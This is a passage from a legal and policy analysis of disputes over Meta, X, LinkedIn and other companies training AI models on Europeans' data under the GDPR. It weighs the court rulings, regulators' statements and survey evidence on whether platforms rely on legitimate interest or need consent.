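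The complaints against X came two months after those against Meta and made the same central demand, that the company ask people before using their data. Meta had announced a future start date, so noyb could try to prevent the training altogether. X users, however, discovered a setting that was already switched on. Objecting then could affect future use of their posts, but the posts might already have been used for training.

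LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, reportedly also trained AI on users' data before updating its privacy policy to mention this. Pesch criticizes Meta's objection form, but she thinks that Meta gave users more control than its rivals did, because it announced its plan and let them opt out. Meta made a related argument in April 2025, saying that it was more transparent than many competitors and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European users' data.

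The comparison suggests that platforms have an incentive not to announce AI training in advance. Meta's advance notice gave noyb, the consumer association and the Hamburg regulator a date by which to act, and the company then spent a year defending itself. A platform that says nothing may avoid that scrutiny until someone notices, although it risks breaking the GDPR's transparency rules.

### Meta's terms for businesses, October and November 2026

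The next dispute concerned websites outside Meta's services. In October 2026 Meta published new commercial terms for business accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* that the terms would have required account holders to let Meta use any content from their linked websites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. A newspaper that linked its site to a Facebook business account would thus have given Meta permission to copy articles from that site.

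The terms were due to take effect on 30 October. News publishers led the opposition, and Meta retreated in stages, which Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, dates as follows:

- On 16 October, a day after Nieman Lab, a journalism news site, first reported on the terms, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use of website content to "advertising and business products".
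- On 23 October it postponed the terms to 20 November.
- On 28 October it promised to consult publishers, and said that this might mean a further delay.
- By 5 November it had suspended the changes indefinitely and taken down the preview of the new terms.

Cole places the removal of "train" after the postponement. Tameez places it before, which is more likely to be right, because Nieman Lab had published an article on the changed wording by 17 October, six days before the postponement.

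Legal experts told Nieman Lab that without the word, the revised terms still gave Meta broad permission to scrape. The remaining verbs included "develop" and "improve", and a company can develop or improve an advertising product by training a model for it.

Courts and competition authorities put more formal pressure on Meta than data-protection regulators did. In late October, the Oslo District Court ruled for the Norwegian media industry and temporarily suspended the terms, according to the country's media association, Mediebedriftene (*Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta*, 2026). Some 180 media companies had supported the case. A Brazilian court also issued a preliminary injunction. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by imposing exploitative terms on publishers and advertisers.

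The GDPR was less useful to these objectors because it protects individuals, not companies. A publisher cannot use it to protect its articles as such. It does apply to personal data on a business's website, such as a photo of an employee, a customer's signed review or a news story about a named person. Those people would not have agreed to Meta's terms, and many would not have known that the business had a Meta account.

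The suspension did not stop all of Meta's collection of website content, because the company's existing terms remain in force. Southern (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the current advertising terms already allow Meta to crawl advertisers' sites, including for training.

The affair also led some European users to return to the objection form for their personal accounts. In late October, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) described two Instagram users who had posted instructions and received emails from Meta accepting their objections. One said the form asked for a reason, a requirement noyb had complained about in 2024. Two successful attempts are weak evidence of how Meta treats objections in general, but they show that people could still opt out 17 months after training began.

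### Private messages and AI agents, December 2026

By late 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) was dealing with a more intrusive source of training data. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users, may need access to users' email or direct messages. After several weeks of questioning large technology companies about such agents, the DPC published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) on 4 December.

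Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data that an agent or similar tool extracted from private messages. The DPC announced that they had made "clear commitments" not to do so. It took a much firmer position than in May 2025, calling such training a serious intrusion into people's private lives and "not compliant with the GDPR". It said it would take further action if necessary to hold the companies to these commitments.

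One of its reasons concerned the people who correspond with a user. If a woman connects an agent to her email account, the agent can read what her sister and her doctor have written to her. She has chosen to use the agent, but they probably do not know that it exists, so they have no practical opportunity to object.

The DPC was less absolute about special category data, such as health information, which an agent may encounter when a user connects a medical or fitness app. The DPC told the companies that they may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which restates the law and leaves open when, if ever, a company could comply. Several companies have promised not to train on special category data, but the DPC is still discussing the issue.

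The statement does not name the companies, so the public cannot tell which ones changed their plans. It is also unclear how the commitments relate to Meta's existing practice. Meta has said that it does not train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. In March 2026 it added a clarification to its 2025 announcement, confirming that it may train on messages shared in this way. Pasting a friend's message into a chatbot is a more deliberate choice than connecting an agent to an entire inbox, but the friend has no say in either case, so the DPC's reasoning about third parties seems to apply to both. However, the DPC's announcement concerns data extracted from messaging services through an agent or "other personalised intelligence tool", and whether that includes a single shared message depends on the details of the commitments, which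 the DPC has not published.

### The disputes in brief

| Company and date | Plan | Who objected | Outcome | State, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, June 2024 | Train Llama on European adults' public posts | noyb, in 11 countries; the DPC | Meta paused at the DPC's request | Meta restarted the plan (April 2025) |
| X, August 2024 | Train Grok on users' posts by default | noyb, in eight countries | Regulators received the complaints | Complaints newly filed (12 August 2024) |
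| Meta, April and May 2025 | Train on public posts and exchanges with Meta AI | Verbraucherzentrale NRW; noyb; Hamburg's regulator | Cologne court refused a provisional ban on 23 May; Hamburg dropped its procedure on 27 May | Training began (27 May 2025); main proceedings remained possible |
| Meta, June to August 2025 | Continue the same training | SOMI | Schleswig-Holstein court dismissed the application for lack of urgency on 12 August | No ruling on lawfulness in that case (August 2025) |
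| Meta, October 2026 | Use content from business customers' websites | Publishers; Norwegian and Brazilian courts; UK competition authority | Meta removed "train", delayed the terms, then suspended them | Suspended indefinitely; older terms in force (November 2026) |
| Several companies the DPC did not name, late 2026 | Train on private messages reached through AI agents | The DPC | Companies committed not to do so | DPC monitoring compliance; talks on special category data continuing (4 December 2026) |

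## The case for training without consent, with a right to object

Meta and LinkedIn both train AI models on European users' content without first asking permission. They rely on legitimate interest and let users opt out, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) reported. The most detailed defence of this approach comes from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which refused to stop Meta's training on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). The companies and sympathetic lawyers make much the same argument:

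1. Developing an AI product is a lawful commercial interest.
2. A company needs a very large amount of data to do it, and needs Europeans' data to make a product that suits Europeans.
3. Training does little harm to any one person, because the posts are already public, the company removes names and other identifiers, and anyone who disagrees can object.
4. The company's interest therefore prevails, and it does not need consent.

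### How much the Cologne ruling settles

Because the proceedings were expedited, the judges only had to find Meta's account of why it needed the data somewhat more likely than not to be true. In main proceedings, they would have to be fully convinced. They also could not refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The judges write that on a summary review they cannot find that users' interests outweigh Meta's, according to the copy of the judgment that Verbraucherzentrale NRW published. Another court could rule against Meta after a full examination of the same training without contradicting them.

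The ruling also covers only part of Meta's plan. The consumer association challenged the use of public content, so the judges did not assess training on people's conversations with Meta's chatbot. The judges rejected the association's arguments about special category data and the DMA on grounds that critics dispute.

Meta supplied much of the evidence about its own safeguards. To establish that the objection form worked, the judges relied on statements by a Meta product manager, which they called statements in lieu of an oath. Making a false formal declaration of this kind is a crime in Germany. Two people from the hearing told Pesch that the statements did not meet the formal requirements. Pesch has no evidence that they were false. She thinks the court could have used them as informal statements, but should then have explained why it believed them.

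Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) says the ruling provides "much-needed legal certainty". Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. A provisional ruling by one regional court cannot provide much certainty, although other courts may find its reasoning persuasive.

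### The commercial interest

Few people dispute that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. The Court of Justice accepted in October 2024 that a legitimate interest can be purely commercial, as long as it is not speculative. Meta told the Cologne court that it wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday, draft texts and create images and audio, all adapted to regional customs. Training was due to start within days, so the judges were satisfied on this point. Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, agreed at the hearing that training AI could be a legitimate interest.

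Pesch also accepts that Meta has an economic interest in improving its Llama model. She objects that the judges never mention Llama, a general-purpose model that other developers can build on, and so could not properly assess the risks. The objection has some force, because a holiday-planning assistant sounds more limited than a model with many possible uses. But when the judges discussed users' expectations, they recognised that Meta was developing a stand-alone model open to everyone.

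### Whether Meta needs European posts

Meta says that its models need varied data to understand European communities, including their dialects, "hyper-local knowledge" and how people in different countries use humour and sarcasm. This is plausible, since a public thread in which people in Cologne joke about a late tram contains dialect and local detail that an encyclopedia lacks.

However, using the posts is legally necessary only if Meta has no less intrusive option that works equally well. Verbraucherzentrale NRW proposed three alternatives: anonymised data, synthetic data (computer-generated examples), and using only people's interactions with Meta's AI. According to DFN's *Infobrief Recht 10 2025* (2025), a legal newsletter from Germany's research network, the court accepted that interactions and synthetic data would not suffice and that full anonymisation would make the data much less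 valuable. *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the judges accepted Meta's argument that less intrusive options would produce an "inferior product".

The judges also considered web scraping, which some legal scholars regard as the most effective way to collect training data. They found that scraping would intrude more on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not apply, and would be less suitable for collecting regional data.

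The association also argued that Meta had to show a need for each piece of data. The court replied that nobody could meet this requirement, so imposing it would contradict the premise that legitimate interest can justify AI training. The court's reply is sound on this narrow point, because one post among billions makes no measurable difference. A test applied post by post would find none of them necessary, even if the model needed the whole collection.

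But it does not establish how large the collection must be or how far back it must go. Meta could, for instance, have trained only on posts published after it announced its plans. The judges' summary of the association's arguments does not include this option. Meta's image research suggests that a smaller collection would have been somewhat worse but still very useful. Language models may respond differently to having less data, and old posts may contain local history that recent ones lack.

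The result also depends heavily on how a company describes its purpose. Meta launched its chatbot in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts. The posts could therefore be necessary only for offering a chatbot better adapted to Europe, which is how the court understood Meta's purpose. Defenders can reply that a company may choose its own lawful aims, and that a method producing a worse product does not achieve the aim equally well. This reply fits the legal test but makes it easy to pass, because almost any useful data is necessary for the best possible product. Most of the protection for users then has to come from the balancing of interests.

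The evidence that European posts improve the product is also thin. The judges thought it at least more likely than not that Meta needed this data to adapt its AI to different regions. Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, yet knows whether training Llama on social media content will substantially improve it. Meta could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with European posts and one without, and comparing how well they handle dialect, local facts and humour. Pesch argues that the GDPR already allows companies to train and test models solely for research. The household-object test of Meta's non-EU image models is a poor substitute for that comparison, because recognising objects is very different from interpreting sarcasm.

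### Why defenders think the harm is small

In assessing harm, the court started from the fact that anyone could already see the posts. Meta and Fuchs both confirmed at the hearing that search engines could find them. The judges considered training another way of processing information that was already exposed, so users would not usually face new social or professional consequences from its disclosure. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concludes from the judgment that the AI later reproducing the data would not be so serious.

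This argument is strongest for information that people want to spread, such as a restaurant owner's post about opening hours. It is weaker for an old public comment that hardly anyone would find. If a chatbot repeated the comment when asked about its author, many more people might see it, without the conversation that explained it. The author could also have deleted it by then.

The judges acknowledged that training on public posts carried risks, since a model might remember and reproduce personal data, a very large number of people would use it, some individuals had posted a great deal, and removing data from a trained model is difficult. But they thought these risks were limited, because a trained model is not an archive of posts and information that appears only once in the training data will probably not reappear unchanged in the output. Meta also told them that it would leave a person's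 data out of future training after an objection, so that the information would gradually fade from its models.

Meta also protects users by removing details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and by storing the data in an unstructured form. Both sides agreed that this did not make the data anonymous. A comment may still identify its author by mentioning a job, a village and an unusual illness. The limits are more obvious for photos, since removing a name from a caption leaves the face in the picture.

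The judges assessed only the effects of training itself. They thought later harms, such as disinformation or manipulation produced with the finished AI, were too hard to predict, and noted that people could take separate legal action over them. Pesch replies that assessing the risks requires knowing how people will use the model. Her objection is strongest where training makes the later harm possible, as when a model reproduces a phone number from a post. Manipulation is less closely connected to the training, because people could use a model for it even if the model had not been trained on European posts.

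The court gave great weight to Meta's interests when balancing them against users' rights. It recognised that the AI would mainly serve commercial purposes, but referred to the goal in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of making Europe a world leader in safe, trustworthy and ethical AI. The judges reasoned that banning the training would strike at the core of Meta's interest. The appeal to the Act is one of the weaker parts of the judgment, because the judges had noted that the Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected, and a broad policy goal does not determine how much weight one company's chatbot should have against its users' rights.

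### Could someone posting in 2012 have expected this?

The court found that users who had posted before 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start training, could not reasonably have expected their posts to be used to train AI. The judges observed that many people had long been unaware of AI and its need for training data. Someone who posted a holiday photo in 2012 might have expected Facebook to use it to improve its services in general, but the judges thought training generative AI went far beyond this.

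They also considered whether the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had changed expectations, since people might from then on have had to expect developers to scrape public web pages. But Meta had not developed this argument. Social networks, including Meta's, also often take measures against scraping, which gave users who knew this a reason to expect less copying of their posts.

For posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, the court found that users could expect AI training because Meta had publicly announced it on 10 June. Meta postponed the plan within days, but the judges thought its general intention remained clear. Fuchs would have preferred 27 May 2025, when training started. His date seems fairer to people who posted in the months between, because they had been told the plan was on hold. A company's own announcement is also an uncomfortable basis for users' expectations, since a company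 could create the expectation it needs by announcing its plans.

The court nevertheless allowed Meta to use the older posts. Users who posted in 2012 would not have expected this use, but in 2025 they could prevent it by objecting or by making their posts private. The judges considered this enough to keep users' interests from outweighing Meta's.

In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz disputes that users had no reasonable expectation that their posts might be used to train AI. He argues that if people had to foresee a technology before a company could use their data for it, the GDPR would make emerging technologies unlawful merely because their details are new, and he compares AI training with search engines around 1998. He also thinks that people who publish on the open internet, where search engines and scrapers are common, can expect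 others to reuse what they post.

Barczentewicz is right that people need not foresee the technical details, but the comparison with search engines is only partly apt. A search result links to the original post and normally disappears some time after the author deletes that post. A trained model can use what it learned from a post without showing the source, and deleting the post does not change the model.

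The court's answer avoids this difficulty but depends on people learning in time that they can object. The woman who posted the 2012 photo may still have an open account but rarely look at it. She would miss a notification in the app, and Meta's email might go to an address she no longer checks. The judges largely did not address her case, because they limited their review to active accounts and asked what an average user would understand.

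LinkedIn initially proposed to go even further back, using data from as early as 2003, according to Pinsent Masons. The data included names, photos, roles and skills as well as public posts and comments. LinkedIn later shortened the period at the DPC's request, but the DPC's statement on the changes does not give the new starting date.

### The safeguards and what outsiders can check

The case for legitimate interest relies heavily on safeguards, and the Data Protection Commission listed Meta's safeguards in May 2025. An ordinary user can confirm that some of them exist, but rarely that they work. The second column of this table is an assessment based on what users and researchers can normally see.

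| Meta's safeguard, as the DPC described it | What someone outside Meta can check |
|---|---|
| Clearer notices, with notifications to all users in 2024 and 2025 | The wording, and whether a particular user received one; not whether all users did |
| A longer notice period | Yes, from the dates of the announcement and the start of training |
| An easier objection form, available in the apps and across Europe for over a year | The form and Meta's confirmation; not whether Meta then leaves the data out |
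| Information on making all published posts private | The setting; not whether Meta had already copied the posts |
| De-identification and filtering of the training data | No, not without access to the data |
| Filters on the model's output | Partly, by trying to make the chatbot reveal personal data |
| Updated assessments of legitimate interest, risks and compatibility with the original purpose | No, unless Meta publishes them, which the GDPR does not require |

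If a chatbot refuses to give someone's phone number, an outside researcher cannot easily tell whether an output filter blocked the number or the model never learned it. These filters usually run alongside the model, so they may no longer protect anyone if Meta releases the model for others to run.

The Cologne court was satisfied with the controls available to users. Facebook users could make all their earlier posts non-public with a single setting, and Instagram users could make their whole account private. The judges recognised that this would make some people much less visible, perhaps unacceptably so, but those people could use the objection form instead. They thought six weeks was long enough to decide. They conceded that users could hardly understand all the technical questions involved, but anyone in doubt was free to object.

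The association reported cases in which the form had failed, but the court treated them as individual problems that did not cast doubt on the whole system. Pesch points out that the manager's statement, as the judges summarised it, covered only how the form worked at that time. A faulty earlier version could have left some users believing they had objected when they had not.

LinkedIn users can object to AI training through a switch in their account settings or a form. CNPD's *LinkedIn and your data* (2025), a notice from Luxembourg's data-protection regulator, advised people to object before training began on 3 November 2025, because data already used for training could not be removed from the system afterwards. Advance notice is very important to the case for an opt-out because an objection made before training can keep a post out of the dataset altogether, whereas a later one mainly affects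 the next model.

Four days after that date, the DPC (2025) announced that LinkedIn had made several changes at its request. The company would use fewer kinds of data, better protect users under 18 and filter potentially sensitive material, such as content about trade unions, from certain pages and groups. The published list does not include removing names or other identifiers, so the part of the Cologne reasoning that relied on de-identification may not apply to LinkedIn.

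The DPC required LinkedIn to report on its safeguards within five months of starting the training. It saw no need for further intervention at that point, but said that it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training. LinkedIn's supporters can cite the DPC's position as evidence that the regulator's main concerns could be satisfactorily addressed, but not as a finding that the opt-out was lawful.

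### Why defenders reject a consent requirement

Developers who scrape the web usually cannot ask for consent from everyone whose data they collect, as DFN also notes. Barczentewicz therefore argues that a general consent requirement would in practice ban large language models.

Privacy groups argue, however, that a social network should ask its users for consent, since it can contact them. Barczentewicz finds this illogical. He says critics would accept legitimate interest where a developer cannot easily inform people, yet demand consent where it is easiest to inform them and let them object. He suspects that critics would later use a consent rule for platforms as a precedent against scraping.

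The inconsistency is less clear than Barczentewicz suggests. Necessity depends on the available alternatives, and a platform, unlike a scraper, can ask its users for consent and train on the posts of those who agree. But contact with users also makes an opt-out more effective, so it supports both sides. Barczentewicz adds that a user's posts often mention other people, whose consent the platform would not get by asking the user. Consent would therefore not solve every problem, but it would still let users decide about their own information.

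He also argues that withdrawing consent after training would create the same difficulty as objecting at that stage. The company could not yet reliably remove the person's data from the model, and deleting the whole model would be disproportionate. But withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the difficulty arises mainly if the finished model still contains the person's data, which he assumes for the sake of argument.

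Barczentewicz's best point is that Meta offered users more control than Article 21 requires. It said it would accept objections before training began and, as he describes it, without conditions. Even if the form asks for a reason, users keep that extra control as long as Meta accepts whatever they write.

Meta's promise to leave out everyone who objects weakens the claim that requiring consent would make training impossible. By making it, Meta accepts that it can do without any particular person's posts. It still needs enough posts overall, and neither the court nor Barczentewicz answers the factual question of whether enough users would agree if asked. Requiring platforms to ask before training on their own users' posts would be much narrower than the blanket ban on using personal data that Freshfields warns would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible.

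## The case for requiring consent

Groups that want platforms to ask before training on people's posts accept that legitimate interest can sometimes justify using personal data without consent. In May 2025 noyb gave the example of a bank's security camera. A thief would never agree to being filmed, so a bank that needed his consent could not protect itself. Nothing comparable prevents a social network from asking its users for consent.

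noyb, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW and the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025), which wrote to Meta five days before training began, all dispute that Meta can rely on legitimate interest. If they are right, consent is the only realistic legal basis left. The most detailed argument is in noyb's *Complaint* (2024), a 36-page document addressed to Ireland's DPC. noyb wrote it against Meta's first plan, when the privacy policy allowed far more than the training that began in 2025, so parts of it no longer fit.

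### What the Court of Justice decided about advertising

The critics rely above all on *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a July 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). Facebook collected data about its users from Meta's other services and from outside websites and apps, linked the data to their accounts, and used the linked data. A German court asked whether legitimate interest could justify this, and the CJEU considered each of Meta's aims separately.

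The Court accepted that direct marketing can be a legitimate interest, as the GDPR's recitals state, but found that personalised advertising failed at the third step, the balancing of interests. It held that although Facebook is free, users cannot reasonably expect it to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, so their rights prevail. The Court added that the processing was particularly extensive and could make people feel that someone was constantly watching their private lives.

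Meta had also named "product improvement" as an aim. The Court did not rule this out as a legitimate interest, but thought it "doubtful" that this aim could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that users could not expect it.

The critics compare AI training with advertising, which pays for the network and which people generally knew Facebook carried. If even using data for advertising requires consent, they say, so must a use that hardly anyone had heard of when they posted. noyb called the case law "crystal clear". The Norwegian Consumer Council argued more modestly that people who shared their data years ago could not have expected AI training either.

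noyb overstates the judgment when it writes that personalised advertising "is not a 'legitimate interest'". Meta lost on the balancing, which depends on the circumstances, so the result does not carry over automatically to another use. Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case*, likewise described as confused some early reports suggesting that Facebook now had to ask for consent to personalise advertising. For the processing that the Court actually considered, however, its paragraph on advertising leaves very little room for legitimate interest.

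### Advertising profiles and training data

Defenders of training reply that it does not aim to single people out, as advertising profiles do. An advertising system might infer from a woman's visits to online shops that she is pregnant, and select ads for her accordingly. A training program processes her posts among billions of others, and its developers have no interest in her as an individual. The 2023 case also involved different data, gathered by tracking people across services and websites, whereas Meta now trains largely on public posts.

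This reply largely answers the Court's concern about surveillance, but it is weaker on scale and users' expectations. The Court also raised those two points in its passage on product improvement, which is closer to AI training than its passage on advertising. Meta trains on the public posts of an enormous number of people, and even the Cologne court found that users had not expected this when they posted before 26 June 2024. For those older posts, only one of the Court's three reasons for doubt, the impact on users, remains seriously in dispute.

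The Cologne judges thought the chance to object made up for the fact that users did not expect this use of their data. Critics can answer with the CJEU's 2023 Meta judgment, which rejected legitimate interest for personalised advertising without mentioning the unconditional right to object to direct marketing under Article 21. If a right to object were enough, one might expect it to have mattered there. Meta can respond that a statutory right protects users less than an objection form that a company announces to them weeks in advance. The Court did not have to decide in either of its Meta judgments whether that difference justifies a different result.

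In *Google Spain*, a 2014 judgment on search engines, the Court held that a search engine's economic interest alone could not justify a serious intrusion. The Norwegian Consumer Council goes too far in also citing the judgment as showing that commercial interests cannot justify scraping even for an index of public websites. Search engines still index the web without consent, and people can request the removal of results for their names, a remedy that resembles an opt-out more than a consent rule.

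The Council has a separate argument under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to obtain consent before they combine personal data from different services. According to a summary of the Cologne ruling by Facultas (2025), an Austrian publisher, the judges found no such combination because Meta does not bring together data about an individual user. This is the same distinction between singling people out and learning from them in bulk, but it is less persuasive here because the Act refers to combining personal data without requiring that the data concern the same person. The Council also invokes a rule against using data from one service in another without consent, and training an assistant on Facebook posts looks closer to that.

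### The 2024 ruling on data minimisation

Max Schrems, noyb's founder, first sued Meta in Austria in 2014 over its use of his Facebook data. His case led to a second important judgment on 4 October 2024. The operative part, published as the CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), applies the principle of data minimisation to advertising. A social network may not use all the personal data it has obtained to target advertising without limiting how old the data can be or distinguishing between types of data.

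The National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024) described the case as concerning data from outside Facebook. The operative part of the ruling also covers data collected on the platform, so it comes closer to addressing users' posts than the 2023 judgment did. Digital Watch's *CJEU*, a news report on the ruling, also described implications for AI training, although the Court ruled only on advertising.

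Meta's training fits half of the description. It has no time limit, because Meta uses public information dating back to when a user opened their account. But it does distinguish between types of data, since Meta leaves out friends-only posts and most private messages. The age of the data may also matter less for training than for advertising. An advertiser today has little use for a user's interest in prams in 2012, but a conversation in dialect from that year can still help a model learn the dialect.

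The ruling also supports limiting how much data companies use more than it supports requiring consent. In *CJEU* (2024), noyb itself stressed that minimisation applies whatever the legal basis, so a company cannot use people's data for advertising indefinitely even if they consent. By the same reasoning, a platform that had obtained consent would still need some limit on the data it uses, and a platform that kept the opt-out might satisfy the principle by dropping its oldest posts.

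### A technology as a purpose

A company must name a specific purpose before anyone can judge which data it needs. In its 2024 privacy policy, Meta said its purpose was to develop and improve "artificial intelligence technology". noyb objected that this was a means rather than a purpose. AI could mean a photo filter, a chatbot, or software for credit scoring, hiring or steering a military drone, so no one can say whether a holiday photo is necessary for all of these uses.

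This was a strong objection to the 2024 wording. It is somewhat weaker now, because Meta later referred more specifically to generative AI for features in its own products, and described a particular kind of assistant to the Cologne court. The objection still applies to general-purpose models. Meta offers Llama models for anyone to download, as noyb pointed out in May 2025. If Meta releases a model trained on Europeans' posts, another company could build a hiring tool on it, whatever Meta's own purpose was.

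Vague plans can also expand. noyb's complaint quotes a May 2024 statement that Meta had told the DPC it would use "posts not comments". A year later, the plan included comments.

noyb is on weaker ground when it argues that making money is not a legitimate interest, and that the interests recognised in the GDPR are mostly defensive, such as preventing fraud. The CJEU had already accepted in 2023 that direct marketing and product improvement might qualify. Four months after noyb filed its complaint, the Court confirmed in another case that a purely commercial interest can be enough.

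### Posts shared for another reason

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* mentions photos of children, parties and holidays as things few people expected to become training data. People had posted them so that others could see them. noyb argues that the only connection between this purpose and AI training is that training needs a lot of data and Meta happens to have it.

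The GDPR's limit on reusing data for incompatible purposes may be the most direct legal route to a consent requirement. Under Article 6(4), such reuse generally requires either consent or a specific law, and no such law covers a commercial chatbot. Critics therefore do not need to prove that training harms anyone, although possible harm is one factor in judging compatibility. Meta won its case in Cologne, but the judges' finding that generative AI went far beyond the service improvements users might have expected supports the critics on this point.

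noyb adds that Meta collected much of the data unlawfully in the first place. Before May 2018, it says, Meta treated the mere use of Facebook as consent. For much of what Meta collected between then and November 2023, noyb argues, the company had no proper legal basis either. Meta then began offering users a choice between paying and accepting personalised advertising, which noyb also considers unlawful. Anything built on the data would inherit the defect.

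noyb's argument that Meta collected the data unlawfully is stronger for some data than for others. The CJEU's 2023 judgment casts real doubt on the data Meta gathered by tracking people across the web, but much less on a photo that a user uploaded for others to see, because storing and displaying the photo is the service she asked for. Since the 2025 training uses public posts, the argument probably does not apply to most of the training data.

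noyb appeals to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The CJEU has struck down or restricted laws that made telecoms companies retain records of everyone's communications, even though governments wanted the records to fight serious crime. noyb asks how using far more data to improve a chatbot could then be proportionate. This comparison, too, is much weaker for public posts than for the private posts the plan had seemed to include, because the retention laws covered whom people had called and where they had been, which they had never chosen to publish.

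### The work of opting out

An opt-out system includes people who do nothing in the training data, whereas a consent rule leaves them out. The critics object to requiring users to act to stay out, as well as to how Meta handled the opt-out.

noyb tested the 2024 procedure. The email's subject line mentioned neither AI nor the right to object. A user who followed the link had to log in, although the link already contained a code that could identify the account, and then landed on the news feed. She had to return to the email and click again to reach the form. The form required her country, her email address and her reasons for objecting. When noyb entered "no reasons given" as the reason, Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds. The reasons therefore seem to have played no part in Meta's decision, but having to supply them could easily have put people off.

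These tests describe the first version of Meta's form. The DPC later obtained an easier one, but only after a year of complaints and discussions. The tests are still good evidence of a conflict of interest, because a platform that wants people's data also has to design the procedure for withholding it.

In May 2025, the Norwegian Consumer Council also criticised Meta for not publishing its assessment of its own interests against those of users. Users asked for grounds relating to their own situation therefore had to guess what Meta had already considered. According to the Council, WhatsApp users received a notice that their exchanges with Meta AI would not be used for training, although the linked terms allowed this. The Council thought this might also break EU consumer law on misleading information.

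It also accused Meta of turning 27 May 2025 into a deadline, although people may object "at any time". Meta does accept later objections, but on the day training began, the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner (2025) warned that objecting could not reverse training already done. The date was therefore a practical deadline, though not a legal one, for anyone who wanted to keep existing posts out of training altogether.

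noyb complained that regulators in several countries had merely told people to opt out, leaving users to protect themselves. Such notices probably did help some people. They do little for someone who never reads a regulator's website.

### What users knew and wanted

noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany to find out how many people had noticed. noyb (2025) published the results in August, about ten weeks after training began, and described the sample as representative.

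| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Had heard of Meta's plans | 73% |
| Instagram users who remembered the notification in the app | 40% |
| Facebook users who remembered the email | 39% |
| Users aged 16 to 30 who remembered Meta informing them | 21% |
| Users over 60 who remembered Meta informing them | 48% |
| Wanted Meta to use their data for AI training | 7% |
| Men who wanted this | 10% |
| Women who wanted this | 4% |

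noyb is a party to the dispute, which is a reason for care with its interpretation. It concluded that at least 68 million people in the EU had never heard of the change. That takes a German result and applies it to all 274 million users in the EU, although press coverage and the lawsuits may have made Germans better informed than others. The arithmetic is also slightly off, since 27% of 274 million is 74 million. noyb's figure corresponds to 25%.

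The figures for the notices measure what people remembered. Some will have read the email in April and forgotten it by summer, so more than 39% may have seen it. Still, an opt-out protects only those who notice it, and among young users just one in five remembered hearing from Meta. Overall, 73% knew of the plans but only 40% or so remembered a notice, which suggests that many learned of the plans from other sources. A smaller company that changed its terms without a public dispute could not count on its users hearing about the change in other ways.

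noyb uses the survey mainly to argue that users had no reasonable expectation of AI training. Here the evidence is mixed. That nearly three quarters had heard of the plans supports the Cologne court's view that people could expect training on *recent* posts. It has no bearing on what the same people expected in 2012. And the 7% figure concerns wishes, whereas the GDPR's balancing test turns partly on expectations. People can fully expect something that they do not want.

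The 7% is better evidence about the effect of the default. If most people who do not want their data used had objected, the opt-out would produce roughly the same result as a consent rule. noyb's announcement does not give the number who objected, so the survey does not show whether this happened. But only about four in ten remember a notice, so it would be surprising if anything close to 93% had filled in the form.

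The question's wording also matters. Someone who does not actively *want* Meta to use her posts might still agree if Meta asked politely and explained why. Some people who told an interviewer they were willing might refuse when the request appeared on their screen.

### Whether a fraction of users would be enough

In May 2025 noyb proposed that Meta ask users for consent, and said that if 10% agreed, that would "clearly be sufficient" to learn European languages. It expected users to agree if Meta offered clear conditions, such as anonymising the data. Three months later, after the survey, Schrems suggested that Meta had avoided asking because users would say "no". These positions are hard to reconcile, since the survey's 7% is below the 10% that noyb had thought sufficient.

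The shortfall from noyb's 10% threshold may not matter much. If the German result held across the EU, about 19 million people (7%) would agree, and noyb did not derive its threshold from an experiment. In Meta's image research, accuracy rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in data. If that amount were 5 points, keeping 10% of the photos would lower accuracy by 5 points, and keeping 7% would lower it by about 1.15 times as much, or just under 6 points. This rough estimate assumes that those who agree post as much as everyone else and that the model learns only from their posts. Meta's language models also learn from many other sources, so the effect on their general abilities should be smaller.

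noyb's own survey supports the objection that willing users may be a skewed sample. Men were two and a half times as likely as women to want their data used, so if users were half men and half women, about 70% of the willing would be men. A developer can correct some of this by giving women's posts more weight, as Meta's researchers did with rare subjects when they sampled photos for DINOv3, but weighting can't make up for people who are missing altogether. If a minority language had 50,000 speakers on Facebook and 7% of them agreed, that would leave 3,500 people, many of whom rarely post in public. noyb's proposal is therefore most convincing for German or French and least convincing for the dialects and local knowledge that Meta gives as its reason for wanting the posts.

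noyb also argues that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models than Meta's without any social media data. That is good evidence that a capable general model does not need Facebook posts. It does not show that such a model would understand a joke in a village group, and companies without a social network often depend on scraping the web, which the Cologne court considered more intrusive.

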